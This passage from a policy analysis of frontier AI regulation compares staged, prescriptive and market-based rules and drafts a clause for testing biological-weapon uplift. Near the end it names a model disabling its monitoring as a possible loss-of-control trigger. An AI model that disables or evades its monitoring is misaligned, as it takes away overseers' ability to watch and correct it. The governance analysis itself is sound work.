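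They make the same recommendation for model evaluations. A broad version of the duty would require "adequate methods" for testing a model. A more detailed version would list the abilities to test and require developers to involve outsiders and consider the results in release decisions. They advised against prescribing a full testing regime in 2024, even in voluntary standards, because developers had the best staff and knew which elicitation techniques worked on their own models. Reporting duties could already be specific, since regulators knew fairly well what information to ask for.

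In the terms used here, a principle about acceptable risk is a loose performance standard. Developers would probably meet it by writing and following a plan, which the regulator would then judge.

US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules and became more principle-based from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially had more expertise than the industry, which is not true of AI. The example still shows that making rules more detailed does not always improve regulation.

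Good practice won't turn into law by itself. Each change needs a reason to act and someone with the power to act, and others may be able to stop it:

| Step | Possible trigger | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a broad duty with close oversight | A serious incident, or enough political support without one | A governor with a veto, or companies that oppose outside access |
| Prescribe procedures for running a test | Several independent teams get similar results with the same procedure | A court, if the regulator lacks the legal power, or a slow standards body |
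| Attach consequences to a score | Repeated trials in which the score predicts what people can do | Developers that withhold models or data needed for the trials |
| Retire an old test | Most new models score near the top | A legislature that wrote the test into a statute and does not amend it |

The second step is already uncertain in New York, where DIGIT probably can't set standards for the quality of tests. A legislature that wants a staged approach should therefore pass the broad duty and the regulator's power to add procedures together. It could also require the regulator to decide by a fixed date whether to add any, and to publish its reasons, so that a delay would at least be visible.

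Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind the staged approach, including that developers can cope with legal uncertainty and that regulators can assess a practice more easily than they can design one. The latter is plausible, since a biologist can spot a bad test without knowing how to build a perfect one, but it holds only if the regulator has people with that kind of expertise.

### Rival positions

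#### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI rules to large developers rather than to individual models, for example to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that a threshold based on training computation misses models that become more capable by using more computation when they answer. It also misses risks that do not come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or two models being more dangerous together. Under their approach, a company could report new abilities at regular intervals without anyone having to decide what counts as a new model.

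They also warn that if a law applied only after a developer found a dangerous ability, the developer would have a reason not to look for one. Covering the whole company from the start avoids this problem.

Entity-based regulation determines who is covered more than what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties ranging from simple transparency to oversight like that of nuclear plants, but don't choose among them. Regulators could combine their approach with any type of testing rule.

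The factual dispute is about whether the most dangerous abilities will stay with a few large companies. If they do, a spending threshold will cover most of the risk, but if small developers can soon build models that help with biological weapons, it will miss some of the most important cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation might be insufficient in that case, though they think the largest developers would still need it.

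#### Minimum standards set by government

Americans for Responsible Innovation and the sponsors of pending bills in New York and Congress want the government to set minimum standards for developers' plans, so that publicly accountable officials, rather than developers, decide how much risk is acceptable.

Supporters of minimum standards disagree with supporters of a slower, staged approach about how much officials know now. The evidence already supports a few standards on how to run a test, but officials would struggle to defend a specific limit on the risk of loss of control.

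#### Competing private regulators

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) develops the idea of regulatory markets, which Hadfield had proposed with Clark. The government would set a required outcome. For example, a model must not help a non-state group develop a biological weapon more than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would compete for developers' business, design tests and requirements to achieve that outcome, and lose their licences if they failed.

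Hadfield thinks current AI governance has two deficits. Companies decide how much risk the public must accept, and there is no established science of measuring or reducing that risk. A market could attract money and talent to the scientific problem while the government kept control of the goal.

Her proposal assumes that governments can judge outcomes even when they don't know the best way to achieve them. This is reasonable for accident rates in self-driving cars, where regulators can count crashes, but doubtful for biological weapons, where a $1.9 million trial could not determine whether models gave novices a modest advantage. A private regulator with weak tests might therefore keep its licence for years.

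Investment could improve the tests, as Hadfield hopes. METR's experience partly supports this but suggests that skilled staff, especially people who can run a complicated trial, are scarcer than money. Private regulators might pay these staff better than a government would, but they would also compete with one another for them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that accept oversight by an authorised private body would receive protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Participation would depend on how much developers fear those lawsuits, because a company that expected to win in court would have little reason to submit to a strict private regulator.

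### A clause that combines the types

A law doesn't have to use only one type for each duty. A combined clause for the biological-weapon example might read:

> 1. The developer shall write, publish and follow a plan for finding out whether each of its frontier models could help a novice make a biological weapon. The plan shall justify the choice of tests and thresholds.
> 2. The developer shall test a version of the model that does not refuse requests and has the tools that users will have. It shall report the number of attempts and the scoring method, and keep the full record for five years.
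> 3. The developer shall also run the regulator's reference tests. If the model scores higher than the reference model, the developer shall send the regulator evidence that its safeguards work and wait 30 days before release.
> 4. The reference model is the most capable model for which a controlled laboratory trial has found no large benefit to novices. The regulator shall review the tests and the reference model every six months.

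Part 1 is management-based, so it lets a developer study threats the regulator has not thought of, such as a new tool that designs experiments. Because the developer must justify its choices, the regulator has grounds to challenge a nearly empty plan like Birch's.

Part 2 is prescriptive and governs the test. It sets only procedures that suit any kind of test, and an inspector can check most of them from the records.

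Part 3 sets an outcome trigger for the model. If the model scores high, the clause requires more evidence and gives the regulator 30 days to examine it. The clause doesn't ban the model, because the score is a poor guide to harm. The regulator would need a separate power to stop a release after the 30 days. The developer has to run the reference tests, so it can't avoid the trigger by skipping them, but it could still run them badly. The regulator should therefore repeat some of them itself.

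The reference model links a cheap test to an expensive one. It builds on METR's proposal to run laboratory trials about twice a year and use them to check the faster tests that developers run on every model. If regulators accepted the 2025 trial as the starting point, almost every new frontier model would set off the trigger, because models have improved so much since. Developers would then have a reason to pay jointly for a new trial. Most of the cost is fixed, and adding another model is fairly simple.

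METR limits its proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a later trial reveals a problem, the developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The clause could require a new laboratory trial before the release of any downloadable model that outscores the reference model.

The other two duties would need a different third part. For cyber ability, the trigger could be a successful break-in on the regulator's own test network, followed by a limited release to defenders. For loss of control, the trigger would have to be something the model did, such as disabling its monitoring, because no score is yet reliable enough to use instead.
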